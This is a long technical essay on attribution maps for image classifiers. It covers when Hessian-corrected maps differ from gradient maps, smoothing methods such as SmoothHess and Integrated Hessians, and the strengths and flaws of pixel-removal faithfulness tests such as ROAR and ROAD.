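Even if the remaining probability is split exactly equally among many rival classes, the theorem's rank-one claim doesn't follow. The proof shows that the small eigenvalues of A are negligible in the Frobenius norm, then assumes that they remain negligible after multiplication by W on both sides. With 1,000 classes and a confidence near one, the 998 small eigenvalues sum to 998e, nearly as much as the large one, which is about 1,000e. They look negligible because the Frobenius norm squares each eigenvalue before adding them. If W maps many of their eigenvectors to the same direction in the image, their effects accumulate.

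A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the image has two regions and that the predicted class has the logit gradient (1, 0). The rivals are all equally likely. Half of them have the gradient (1, 1) and the other half (−1, −1), perhaps because they belong to two families of similar objects. The rivals' average gradient is zero, so with a confidence of 0.9, g = (−0.1, 0). CAFO gives all the credit to region 1. The Hessian is

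H = 0.1 × [1.9, 1; 1, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This matrix is the same whether there are two rivals or two million. It doesn't approach rank one, and Hg doesn't point along g. If λ2 equals the largest eigenvalue of H, CASO gives region 2 a 20 per cent share of the absolute credit, however many classes there are.

This problem could not show up in the random linear models, because independent random gradients point in many different directions and their effects are spread thinly. A trained network's gradients are probably more alike. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, for instance, and their logits probably respond to many of the same pixels. So the theorem also requires that the rivals' logit gradients don't vary too much along a few shared directions.

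The CASO and CAFO maps agree whenever g is an eigenvector of H, which is a weaker condition than H having rank one. If the two families instead had gradients (0, 1) and (0, −1), H would still have two nonzero eigenvalues, but g would be an eigenvector of H and the maps would be identical. The Hessian can therefore have substantial curvature in other directions without affecting the explanation.

### Confidence makes the Hessian small

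Confidence has little influence on the balance between the two parts of H. Since g is (1 − p1) times a difference between logit gradients, the part along g is proportional to p1(1 − p1), while the part containing C is proportional to 1 − p1. The weight of C relative to the part along g is therefore proportional to 1/p1, so raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.99 roughly halves it if the logit gradients and the rivals' shares stay the same.

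Both parts shrink, however. Along any direction, the curvature is a variance, and a variance is never larger than the average squared distance from a fixed value. Taking the predicted class's slope as that value gives

L ≤ (1 − p1) M²

where L is the largest eigenvalue of H and M is the largest distance between the predicted class's logit gradient and a rival's. The number of classes doesn't appear in this limit. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for A alone, whose largest eigenvalue is at most twice the difference between 1 and the top probability.

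Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the matrix is small when a model is confident and large when the probabilities are nearly uniform. The second conclusion depends on the number of classes. *Logit-Coordinate Generative Models for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Tabular Data* (2026) proves that the largest eigenvalue of A never exceeds 1/2, a value it reaches when two classes split the probability evenly. With 1,000 equally likely classes, every nonzero eigenvalue of A is only 0.001, and whether H has a large eigenvalue depends on how the logit gradients align. Zhang and colleagues' upper limit on H is too low in some cases. For an even split between two classes, with each logit equal to one input, it gives 1/4 when the true value is 1/2.

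A small Hessian matters because of the fixed margin in the size penalty, λ2 = L/2 + 10. The numbers by which CASO divides the parts of the gradient then lie between 20 and L + 20, so they become almost equal when L is small. A standard inequality then limits the angle between the CASO and CAFO maps:

sin(angle) ≤ L / (L + 40)

If L is 20, the maps can differ by at most 19 degrees, and if L is 2, by less than 3 degrees. Raising the confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the upper bound on L to a tenth if the logit gradients stay the same. As long as the logit gradients stay bounded, the two maps therefore converge as the confidence approaches one, whatever the number of classes or the rank of H.

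### The same Hessian with different penalties

A three-class example shows how much the margin can hide. The image has two regions, and the logit gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first class is the label. This gives

g = (−0.6, 0.1)

H = [0.24, −0.04; −0.04, 0.59]

and L is about 0.595. The table shows region 2's share of the absolute credit. In its second row, the confidence rises to 0.99 while the two rivals keep the same relative probabilities. The last column sets the margin in proportion to L, so that it shrinks when the Hessian does.

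| Confidence | CAFO | CASO, margin 10 | CASO, margin 0.1 | CASO, margin 0.168 × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 14.3% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 0.99 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 30.9% |

At a confidence of 0.40, the Hessian seems irrelevant with the published margin, but it more than doubles region 2's share with a margin of 0.1. At a confidence of 0.99, this effect nearly disappears even with a margin of 0.1, though much of it returns when the margin shrinks along with L. The classifier has three classes throughout, so a large number of classes can't explain why CASO and CAFO agree in the second row.

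The 38.5 per cent isn't necessarily a better answer. With such a small margin, the best image change is −1.1 in region 1 and 0.7 in region 2, and the quadratic approximation to the loss may be poor that far from the image. In a real network, a change of that size might also switch many ReLUs. A larger margin would make the change smaller but weaken the correction.

A fixed margin also makes the result depend on the units of the pixel values. Rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 and adjusting the first layer to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged, but makes every slope 255 times smaller and every entry of the Hessian 65,025 times smaller. An L of 20 falls to 0.0003, and a margin of 10 then removes almost all of the correction. A margin proportional to L would avoid this problem.

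On ImageNet, the maps became more alike as confidence rose, as the theorem would lead one to expect, but a shrinking Hessian and a fixed margin would produce the same pattern. The shrinkage is probably the main cause, because confidence affects the size of H far more than the balance between its parts. It can't be the only cause if low-confidence images also tend to have several strong rival classes, which would make C larger. Singla and colleagues found that the maps differed a lot at low confidence, which suggests that L was large enough there to matter despite the margin.

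SE-ResNet-50 supports this interpretation. When the logits themselves curve, the Hessian gains another term:

H = W A Wᵀ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

where ∇²z_k is the Hessian of logit k. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* derives this split and treats the second term as negligible for confident predictions, since each p_k − y_k is then close to zero. But W A Wᵀ shrinks at about the same rate, so confidence alone doesn't make the curvature of the logits small in comparison. Nothing in the theorem implies that the total Hessian should line up with the gradient in such a network. The total does become small, though, and with a fixed margin that is enough to make the maps agree. It's also possible that this network's logits curve too little to affect the result.

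### Later work has not varied the number of classes

No later study appears to have compared the CASO and CAFO maps of otherwise similar networks trained with different numbers of classes. Wang and colleagues used the formula on datasets with different numbers of classes, but to test whether a curvature penalty makes attributions more stable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* cites the 2019 paper but uses only ten-class datasets.

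Mehrotra comes closest to testing this. He ran both methods on 1,000-class ImageNet networks and 200-class bird networks, and their average faithfulness scores were equal on every network. The comparison wasn't designed to test the number of classes, and the images differ as well. One would also expect little difference between 200 and 1,000 classes, because with equal rivals and high confidence the ratio is only 0.07 for 200 classes and 0.03 for 1,000. Networks with two, four and ten classes would be more informative.

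Experiments have varied the number of classes while measuring a different Hessian, that of the loss with respect to the network's coefficients. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) trained small networks to separate k clusters of random points and found that the number of large eigenvalues exactly matched the number of classes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) found a similar pattern in an image classifier with 28 million coefficients, trained on several datasets.

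These results need not contradict the theorem, even though they associate more classes with more large eigenvalues. They average the curvature over many examples from every class, and each class can add its own direction to the average. The pixel Hessian describes the loss for a single image, where only one or two competing classes may matter.

Checking whether the Hessian changes the map for a particular image takes only one Hessian-vector product, Hg. If Hg is a multiple of g, then without a sparsity term, CASO and CAFO produce the same map for every valid size penalty. Otherwise, the Hessian changes the map's direction, and the size penalty determines how visible the change is.

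## Can second-order information be recovered when the logits have no curvature?

A ReLU network's logit is piecewise linear, so a Hessian correction leaves its map unchanged. Averaging Hessians over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, doesn't help either. Each copy almost certainly lands inside a linear piece, where the Hessian is zero, so the average is also zero.

The gradients at those copies do differ, because the noise moves the image across kinks, where the gradient jumps. These jumps contain all the information about how a logit's slopes change. Turning them into a Hessian requires spreading each jump over some distance, and the result depends on that distance.

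### Smoothing every ReLU

The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of the same general shape:

s_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) replaces ReLU with softplus after training, without changing the network's weights. Softplus approaches ReLU as its parameter β grows. Its second derivative peaks at β/4 where z = 0, and the area under the peak is always 1, the size of ReLU's jump in slope. When β is large, the peak is so narrow that the logits again have almost no curvature at most images. A smaller β widens the peak enough for curvature to appear at the image, but it also changes the function being explained.

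Both effects appear in the saturating classifier, f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). At the image (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1. With β = 10, every entry of the Hessian is −0.0005. With β = 1, every entry is −0.20, but the output at the image falls from 1 to 0.69. The negative sign is correct in both cases because each region adds less to the output when the other is present. The original classifier's Hessian is zero, so it provides no correct size for these entries.

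Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, use the same replacement to describe how each input affects the top logit. By default they compute only the diagonal of the Hessian, because the computation for the full matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs. The diagonal leaves out interactions between inputs, which are the main reason to compute a Hessian.

### Blurring the whole network

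*SmoothHess* leaves the ReLUs alone and blurs the network's output instead. The blurred output at an image is the average of the original output over nearby images, weighted by a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad's average of signed slopes is the gradient of this same blurred network. The blurred network has no kinks, so its Hessian exists everywhere, and one can estimate it using only gradients of the original network:

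Ĥ = (1/n) Σ_k ε_k ∇f(x + ε_k)ᵀ / σ²

Each ε_k is a fresh draw of noise. The entry for pixels i and j is the average, over all draws, of the noise in pixel i times the slope of pixel j, divided by σ². It is positive if pixel j's slope tends to be higher when pixel i is brighter. A final step averages the table with its transpose, because a finite sample can give different entries for i–j and j–i.

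For max(0, x) at x = 0.1, with σ = 0.5 and noise draws of +0.5 and −0.5, the second derivative is zero at both noisy points, but the slopes are 1 and 0. The estimator therefore gives (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0) / (2 × 0.25) = 1, where the 2 is the number of draws. With many random draws, the estimate converges to 0.78, the second derivative of the blurred function.

The formula comes from Stein's lemma, an identity about Gaussian noise. In its usual form, the lemma equates this average with the average Hessian, but only if the gradient has no jumps. A ReLU network's gradient does have jumps, and its average Hessian is zero. *SmoothHess* proves that, for ReLU networks and other functions with bounded slopes, the formula gives the Hessian of the blurred function instead.

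To measure how much missing credit this recovers, we can put the blurred gradient and Hessian of the saturating classifier into the corrected form of integrated gradients, s_i × (g_i − ½(Hs)_i), with a blank baseline. Integrated gradients itself gives each region 0.5.

| Noise σ | Blurred slope | Hessian entry | Corrected credit per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
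| 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.46 |

With σ = 0.2, a normal setting for SmoothGrad, the noise hardly ever reaches the kink, so the correction recovers almost nothing. With σ = 1 the correction recovers nearly everything, but the noise is then as large as the difference between a region's presence and its absence, and would make a photograph unrecognisable.

Size is the main obstacle for photographs. Even an image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so its table has 9.4 million entries. The number of noisy copies that guarantees a given accuracy also grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Multiplying each term by a vector v as it comes in avoids storing the table, since ε_k times the number ∇f(x + ε_k)ᵀv is a vector with only 3,072 entries, but the sampling error remains.

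### A better fit near the image

To test the method, *SmoothHess* measures how well different Taylor expansions predict a network's output near an image. The researchers drew random images within a fixed distance of the original, predicted the output at each one and averaged the squared errors. These are the results for the predicted class's logit in an 18-layer ReLU network, over 100 CIFAR-10 test images:

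| Expansion | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SoftPlus gradient | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.52 |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

At a distance of 0.25, the root-mean-square error is 0.55 with the plain gradient, 0.11 with SmoothGrad and 0.03 with the smoothed Hessian added. The plain gradient's squared error roughly quadruples each time the distance doubles. If it came mainly from ignoring smooth curvature, it would grow sixteenfold, so the main problem seems to be that the slope at the exact image differs from the overall slope around it. SmoothGrad removes most of that error by averaging gradients. Adding the Hessian then reduces the remaining error by a factor of 13 at the shortest distance and about 4 at the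 other two.

SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance. The researchers tried more than 100 values of β for SoftPlus and only three of σ, so the comparison favoured SoftPlus if anything. They suggest that SoftPlus does worse because it smooths each unit inside the network, which doesn't weight the surrounding images evenly. To illustrate this, they trained a network to output K × x1 × x2, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the signs of the two inputs. The average interaction is 2.5 where the four regions meet. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all but the smallest amounts of noise, while SoftPlus came close only in a narrow range of β.

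A good fit doesn't imply that the map ranks the pixels correctly. A distance of 0.25 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each by about 0.0045, whereas integrated gradients depends on images all the way to the baseline. Random changes are also a weak test of interactions, because the Hessian's contribution to the prediction, averaged over all directions, depends only on the sum of its diagonal entries. Some of the improvement could therefore come from predicting the logit's average rise or fall around the image, which doesn't require knowing which pixels interact.

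Another experiment depends more on direction. The researchers used each expansion to look for the image change of a given size that would most reduce the predicted class's probability, which is similar to CASO without its sparsity penalty. With changes of size 0.2, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.5 per cent with the plain gradient, 42.0 per cent with SmoothGrad and 38.5 per cent with both SmoothGrad and SmoothHess. So the Hessian improved the direction, but most of the gain came from averaging the gradients. With changes of size 1, adding the Hessian made the attack slightly weaker, leaving 4.5 per cent accuracy instead of zero.

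### Integrated Hessians

A path from a baseline to the image crosses kinks far from the image, so the gradients along it contain information that a small amount of blurring cannot capture. Janizek and colleagues use this information in Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice to assign credit to pairs of pixels. Butler and colleagues later extended the method to larger groups of pixels by applying integrated gradients three or more times.

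Let φ_i(x) be pixel i's credit after the first application. The second application divides it among all the pixels, and for two different pixels the result is

Γ_ij = s_i s_j ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αγ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αγs) dα dγ

where s = x − x′, α is the position on the first path and γ the position on the second. A pixel's entry with itself has the same form plus a term for its ordinary slope:

s_i ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + αγs) dα dγ

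The pair credits add up to the single-pixel credits because integrated gradients is complete. Applying completeness to φ_i gives

Σ_j Γ_ij = φ_i(x) − φ_i(x′) = φ_i(x)

The credit at the baseline, φ_i(x′), is zero because no pixel has changed there. Adding up the rows then gives f(x) − f(x′).

For the product classifier, f = x1 × x2, the first application gives the head x1 × ∫α x2 dα = x1x2/2, and the wing gets the same. The second application splits each half equally, so all four entries equal x1x2/4, or 0.25 at the image. The formula gives the same value because the mixed second derivative is 1 and the average of αγ is ¼. Each row sums to 0.5, the region's integrated-gradients credit.

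The two positions matter only through their product, so the double integral reduces to a single one. Writing t = αγ,

Γ_ij = s_i s_j ∫₀¹ (−t log t) ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + ts) dt

The weight −t log t is zero at both ends of the path and largest about 37 per cent of the way from the baseline. Integrated Hessians therefore gives no weight to curvature at the image itself, the only curvature an ordinary Hessian measures. In the saturating classifier, the kink is halfway along the path, where the weight is 0.35. Each region's slope drops by 1 there, and the other region accounts for half of that drop, so the head–wing entry is −½ × 0.35 = −0.17.

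Janizek and colleagues give an example in which integrated gradients and the Hessian at the point being explained are both zero. A network has two on–off inputs, and its output is high only when exactly one of them is on. When both are on, the output returns to its baseline value, and integrated gradients assigns zero to each input. The Hessian is also zero because the network has saturated. Integrated Hessians assigns each input an interaction of 5.48 with itself and −5.48 with the other. These values sum to zero, but they show that either input alone would have raised the output.

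In practice the method still needs SoftPlus, because a program that samples second derivatives along the path would miss every kink. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 sample points were enough for most problems and fewer than 300 for all. A smaller β needs fewer points, but again the function being explained is smoother. On simulated data with ten inputs and 20 interacting pairs, the method identified the important pairs about as well as Shapley-based methods that take far more computation.

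For x1 × x2, Integrated Hessians gives half the credit to the pair and a quarter to each input on its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that the pair should get all of it, because the two inputs matter only jointly. Their alternative takes the output with both inputs present, subtracts the outputs with each one alone, and adds back the output with neither. This gives 1 for the product classifier and −1 for the saturating one, without derivatives or smoothing. It is a cleaner answer for two regions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added region.

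### How H-Sets builds its groups

Mehrotra's method, H-Sets, avoids computing a full table of pixel pairs. It uses rows of the logit's Hessian to find pixels that act together and then credits each group with gradients along a path:

1. Outline the parts of the image with Segment Anything, and compute an integrated-gradients map.
2. Choose the most highly credited pixel value inside an outline as the seed.
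3. Compute the seed's row of the Hessian, and add the pixel values whose entries exceed 0.5.
4. Repeat step 3 from the values just added, until the set has 2,000 members (3,000 for bird photographs) or no more qualify.
5. Start again from a seed in another outline, until there are five sets.
6. For random subsets of each set, average the absolute slope along the line from the baseline to the image, in the direction that changes the whole subset at once. The set's score is the total over its subsets.

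Step 3 requires smoothing the network. Mehrotra found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions and chose a different approximation. The printed formula approximates ReLU's slope rather than ReLU itself, so the program presumably uses it only during back-propagation.

Mehrotra doesn't use the Hessian for scoring because it can vanish where the network has saturated. The same problem should affect the choice of sets, since the seed's row comes from the Hessian at the image. Step 3 also accepts only positive entries, so it can group a head and a wing if the classification requires both, but not if either one is enough, because the entry is then negative.

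A set's score includes whatever its pixels contribute separately, as well as their interaction, because the scoring formula adds up the subsets without subtracting any of them. Mehrotra nevertheless describes the scores as estimates of the Harsanyi dividend, which for a pair is the same calculation that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use. Five sets of 2,000 pixel values cover at most 7 per cent of those in a photograph, so the map is sparse however much of the image the network uses.

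### Seeds, outlines or the Hessian?

An H-Sets map uses Segment Anything, integrated gradients and the Hessian, so a good map isn't necessarily evidence that the second-order information helped. Mehrotra varied the outlines and the seeds separately and scored the results with ROAD, which replaces the pixels a map credits most with noisy averages of their neighbours and measures the drop in the model's output. The table shows the published scores averaged over four networks, and higher is better.

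| Seeds | Outlines | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Segment Anything | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | None | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Random | Segment Anything | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Random | None | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The seeds matter more than the outlines. When the seeds are not chosen with integrated gradients, the outlines make no difference, and on the bird images the method scores lower than a plain integrated-gradients map, which averages 0.60. With seeds chosen that way, the outlines help a little, though on ImageNet the whole benefit comes from one of the four networks. QuickShift, an older segmentation program, does almost as well as Segment Anything.

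The outlines may have so little effect because the published algorithm uses them only to pick seeds, although the main text describes them as keeping merges within a region where possible. They also don't seem to force the map onto the object. When Mehrotra tested a digit classifier whose training images contained a patch that revealed the label, the map highlighted the patch. Mehrotra attributes this to the Hessian, but integrated gradients could have placed the seed on the patch.

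The evidence that the Hessian itself helps is weak. On one ImageNet network, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend, as the threshold in step 3 moved from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra interprets this as robustness, but the score would also change little if it hardly mattered which pixels the Hessian selected. Limiting each set to 250 members raised the score from 0.37 to 0.42, and a single set did almost as well as five. Mehrotra doesn't report the more direct test of growing sets of the same size from the same seeds without the Hessian, perhaps by adding the nearest pixels or the next most highly credited ones.

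### Networks whose logits do curve

Vision transformers commonly use an activation called GELU, which is smooth already:

GELU(z) = z × G(z)

GELU multiplies its input z by G(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. *DAVE* (2026), a paper on attribution for vision transformers, treats G(z) as a gate that lets through part of the signal. GELU's slope is G(z) + z × g(z), where g is the Gaussian density. The second term appears because the gate changes smoothly with z, whereas a ReLU's gate is either open or shut. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives the second derivative as g(z)(2 − z²), which peaks at 0.80 when z = 0 and falls to a minimum of −0.11 at z = −2 and z = 2. Unlike SoftPlus, GELU therefore curves downwards in places. Attention layers add further curvature because they multiply quantities that all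 depend on the image.

A Hessian correction therefore changes the map of a vision transformer's logit without any artificial smoothing. Whether it improves the map is a separate matter. For a single GELU with a baseline of zero, we can compare gradient times input with the corrected version:

| Input z | True output | Gradient times input | With Hessian correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
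| 3 | 3.00 | 3.04 | 3.18 |

At z = 1 the correction halves the error. At z = 3 it more than quadruples the error, because it applies the slight downward curvature at the input to the whole path back to the baseline, while the curve bends strongly upwards near zero. Integrated gradients gives the true output in both cases.

Curvature in the activations does not always reach the output in full, because contributions from different layers can cancel. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) compares five activations in small six-layer networks and separates the network's curvature from that of the loss function. Among the trained networks, those with smooth activations had more network curvature, though training reduced it by 78 per cent in the GELU network. These measurements are with respect to the coefficients, so the figure for pixels could be quite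 different.

No published study seems to compare first-order and second-order maps for a vision transformer's logits. Mehrotra tested only convolutional networks and expects H-Sets to be difficult to adapt to transformers.

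## Can faithfulness be tested by removing pixels?

For a toy classifier with two regions, we can work out by hand what each region contributes. Nobody can do this for a photograph, so researchers usually test maps by removing pixels. They rank the pixels by credit, replace them with something uninformative, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the model's output as more pixels are replaced. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, because the pixels the model relies on are replaced first.

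### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score is the average output over the whole removal, which equals the area under the curve when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. The insertion score starts from a blank image instead and restores the most credited pixels first. For an image with N pixels, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores in effect as

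deletion = (1/N) Σ_{k=1}^{N} p_c(image with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/N) Σ_{k=1}^{N} p_c(blank image with the top k pixels restored)

where p_c is the probability of the class in question. The blank image, or fill, can be black, a uniform average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a bird classifier gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.1 when the image is blank. The head adds 0.5, the wing 0.2, the branch 0.1 and the sky nothing, so the full image gets 0.9.

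| Order of credit | Output after each deletion | Deletion score | Output after each insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, branch, sky | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sky, branch, wing, head | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts deletion from insertion, which here gives 0.6 for the correct order and −0.2 for its reverse.

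Some tests remove the least credited pixels first, so the output should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. This is nearly the same as insertion, because restoring only the most credited pixels gives the same image as removing all the others, provided the fill is the same. The insertion curve is then the least-credited-first curve read backwards.

Only the order of the pixels affects these scores, so a method can get the size of every credit wrong, or violate completeness, without affecting its score. A Hessian correction that changes the sizes but not the order doesn't improve the score. Sparse maps also create ties. In a greyscale image, CAFO's sparsity penalty leaves the surviving pixels in their original order, so its curve matches the loss gradient's (ranked by absolute value) until all the nonzero pixels have been removed. The remaining pixels, at least three quarters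 of the image, all have zero credit, so the rest of the curve depends on how the program breaks ties.

Removing pixels also tests how much each pixel contributes to the prediction, rather than how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in that pixel. In Ancona and colleagues' example of the two investments, the second has the larger gradient, but removing the first lowers the prediction far more. The gradient would therefore do badly on a deletion test even though its slopes are correct.

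The deletion score is 0.5 for the saturating toy classifier and 0 for the product toy classifier, whichever region is removed first. This difference has nothing to do with the maps, so scores are only comparable for the same model and the same images.

### Lost evidence or a damaged image?

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph with many pixels removed is unlike any image the network was trained on. The network's output may fall for that reason, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

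Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the evidence. More than four fifths of the original fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

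They also built an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, and removed the 12 useless inputs first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

The damage from removing pixels can bias the comparison between methods because it may not lower every method's curve equally. Removing pixels according to a speckled gradient map leaves thousands of small holes scattered over the image, while using a coarse map removes one large patch, and one kind of damage may affect the network much more than the other.

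### ROAR retrains the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most credited 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A greater fall means a better map.

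They tested 18 ways of computing credit on three datasets. They also tried keeping the most credited pixels and replacing the others. Together, these tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 networks, five for each altered dataset. As controls, they used random rankings and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the trained network.

The table shows accuracy in per cent when only a tenth of the pixels remain. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs. Lower accuracy is better when the test removes the top 90 per cent of pixels, and higher is better when it keeps the top 10 per cent.

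| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 | 12.4 | 55.3 |

In the removal test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random rankings. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did far better than any of them.

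The poor result for the two basic methods depends partly on the sign of the credits. The rankings ran from the most positive value to the most negative, so the last tenth left in the image contained the most negative pixels rather than the least important ones. If a large negative slope can mark the object as well as a large positive one, as Smilkov and colleagues argued with their example of white and dark balls, then removing the top 90 per cent leaves some of the best evidence in place. This would also explain why both methods beat random rankings when the test kept the top tenth. When Hooker and colleagues squared the credits, which removes the sign, both methods did slightly better than random.

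Hooker and colleagues considered the keeping test less useful because the methods scored closer together. But the ranking also changes, with integrated gradients last in the table's removal columns and first in its keeping columns.

### A retrained network is a different network

Retraining deals with the damage caused by removing pixels, but the test then measures the accuracy of a different network from the one that produced the maps. If the original network recognises a bird only by its beak, a faithful map highlights the beak. Once the beak is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the bird by its feathers. The map then gets a poor score because accuracy stays high.

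Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this. They argued that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. Testing several removal levels can help reveal this redundancy, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is gone. But the test still measures what the dataset contains more directly than what the original network used.

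*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small example in which the ROAR score improves when a map becomes less informative about the model. An image has two random pixels, and the label depends only on the first. The original map credits the first pixel for one model and the second for another. Always ranking the first pixel higher improves the average ROAR score, but the resulting map contains no information about which model it explains.

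They found something similar on real images, where blurring the finished maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though the blur used neither the network nor the photograph. Smoothness also appeared to help in an earlier experiment, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). There, removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients had no effect on accuracy in ROAR until 70 per cent were gone, while four other methods did much better. The two best of these produced smooth maps, and smoothing the maps of a third, which had scored slightly lower, brought it about level with them.

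A better score after blurring may be legitimate. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it can average out speckle and so rank regions more accurately. Another result from Song and colleagues casts more doubt on the test. They removed 90 per cent of each image in a dataset of 200 bird species, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks were right 62 per cent of the time with single pixels missing and 5 per cent with a rectangle missing, though neither method used the classifier to choose what to remove. Accuracy was even lower with the rectangle than with SmoothGrad-Squared on Birdsnap, although the datasets and training differed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, so at least some of its success may come from the shape of the removed regions.

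The amount of training ROAR requires also limited its use. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran it only on CIFAR-10, where testing eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats already took 120 training runs.

### ROAD makes the holes harder to see

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a perfect map highlights removes the object, but leaves a flat grey patch in its place, and a retrained network can use the patch to find the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on only the positions of the missing pixels, and for one attribution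 method it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent with the full photographs.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. If a neighbour is also missing, its value is unknown too, so the program solves a system of equations with one for each missing pixel. It then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to recognise pixels that exactly match the average of their neighbours.

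Rong and colleagues compared eight methods, four based on integrated gradients and four on guided back-propagation, a variant of the plain gradient. They ranked the methods under different versions of the test and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least credited first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
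| Most against least credited first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most credited first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least credited first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a constant fill, reversing the removal order produced an unrelated ranking of the methods. For example, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of its group of four in one order and the best in the other. With the neighbour fill, retraining changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Testing one method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903, which made the test practical for large networks.

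With an agreement of 0.58, the two orders can still produce considerably different rankings. Rong and colleagues point out that this may be legitimate, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Agreement also doesn't prove that either ranking is correct, because both could share a bias. One possible bias is towards blurred maps. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the maps' ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved their ROAR scores.

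### Faithfulness correlation

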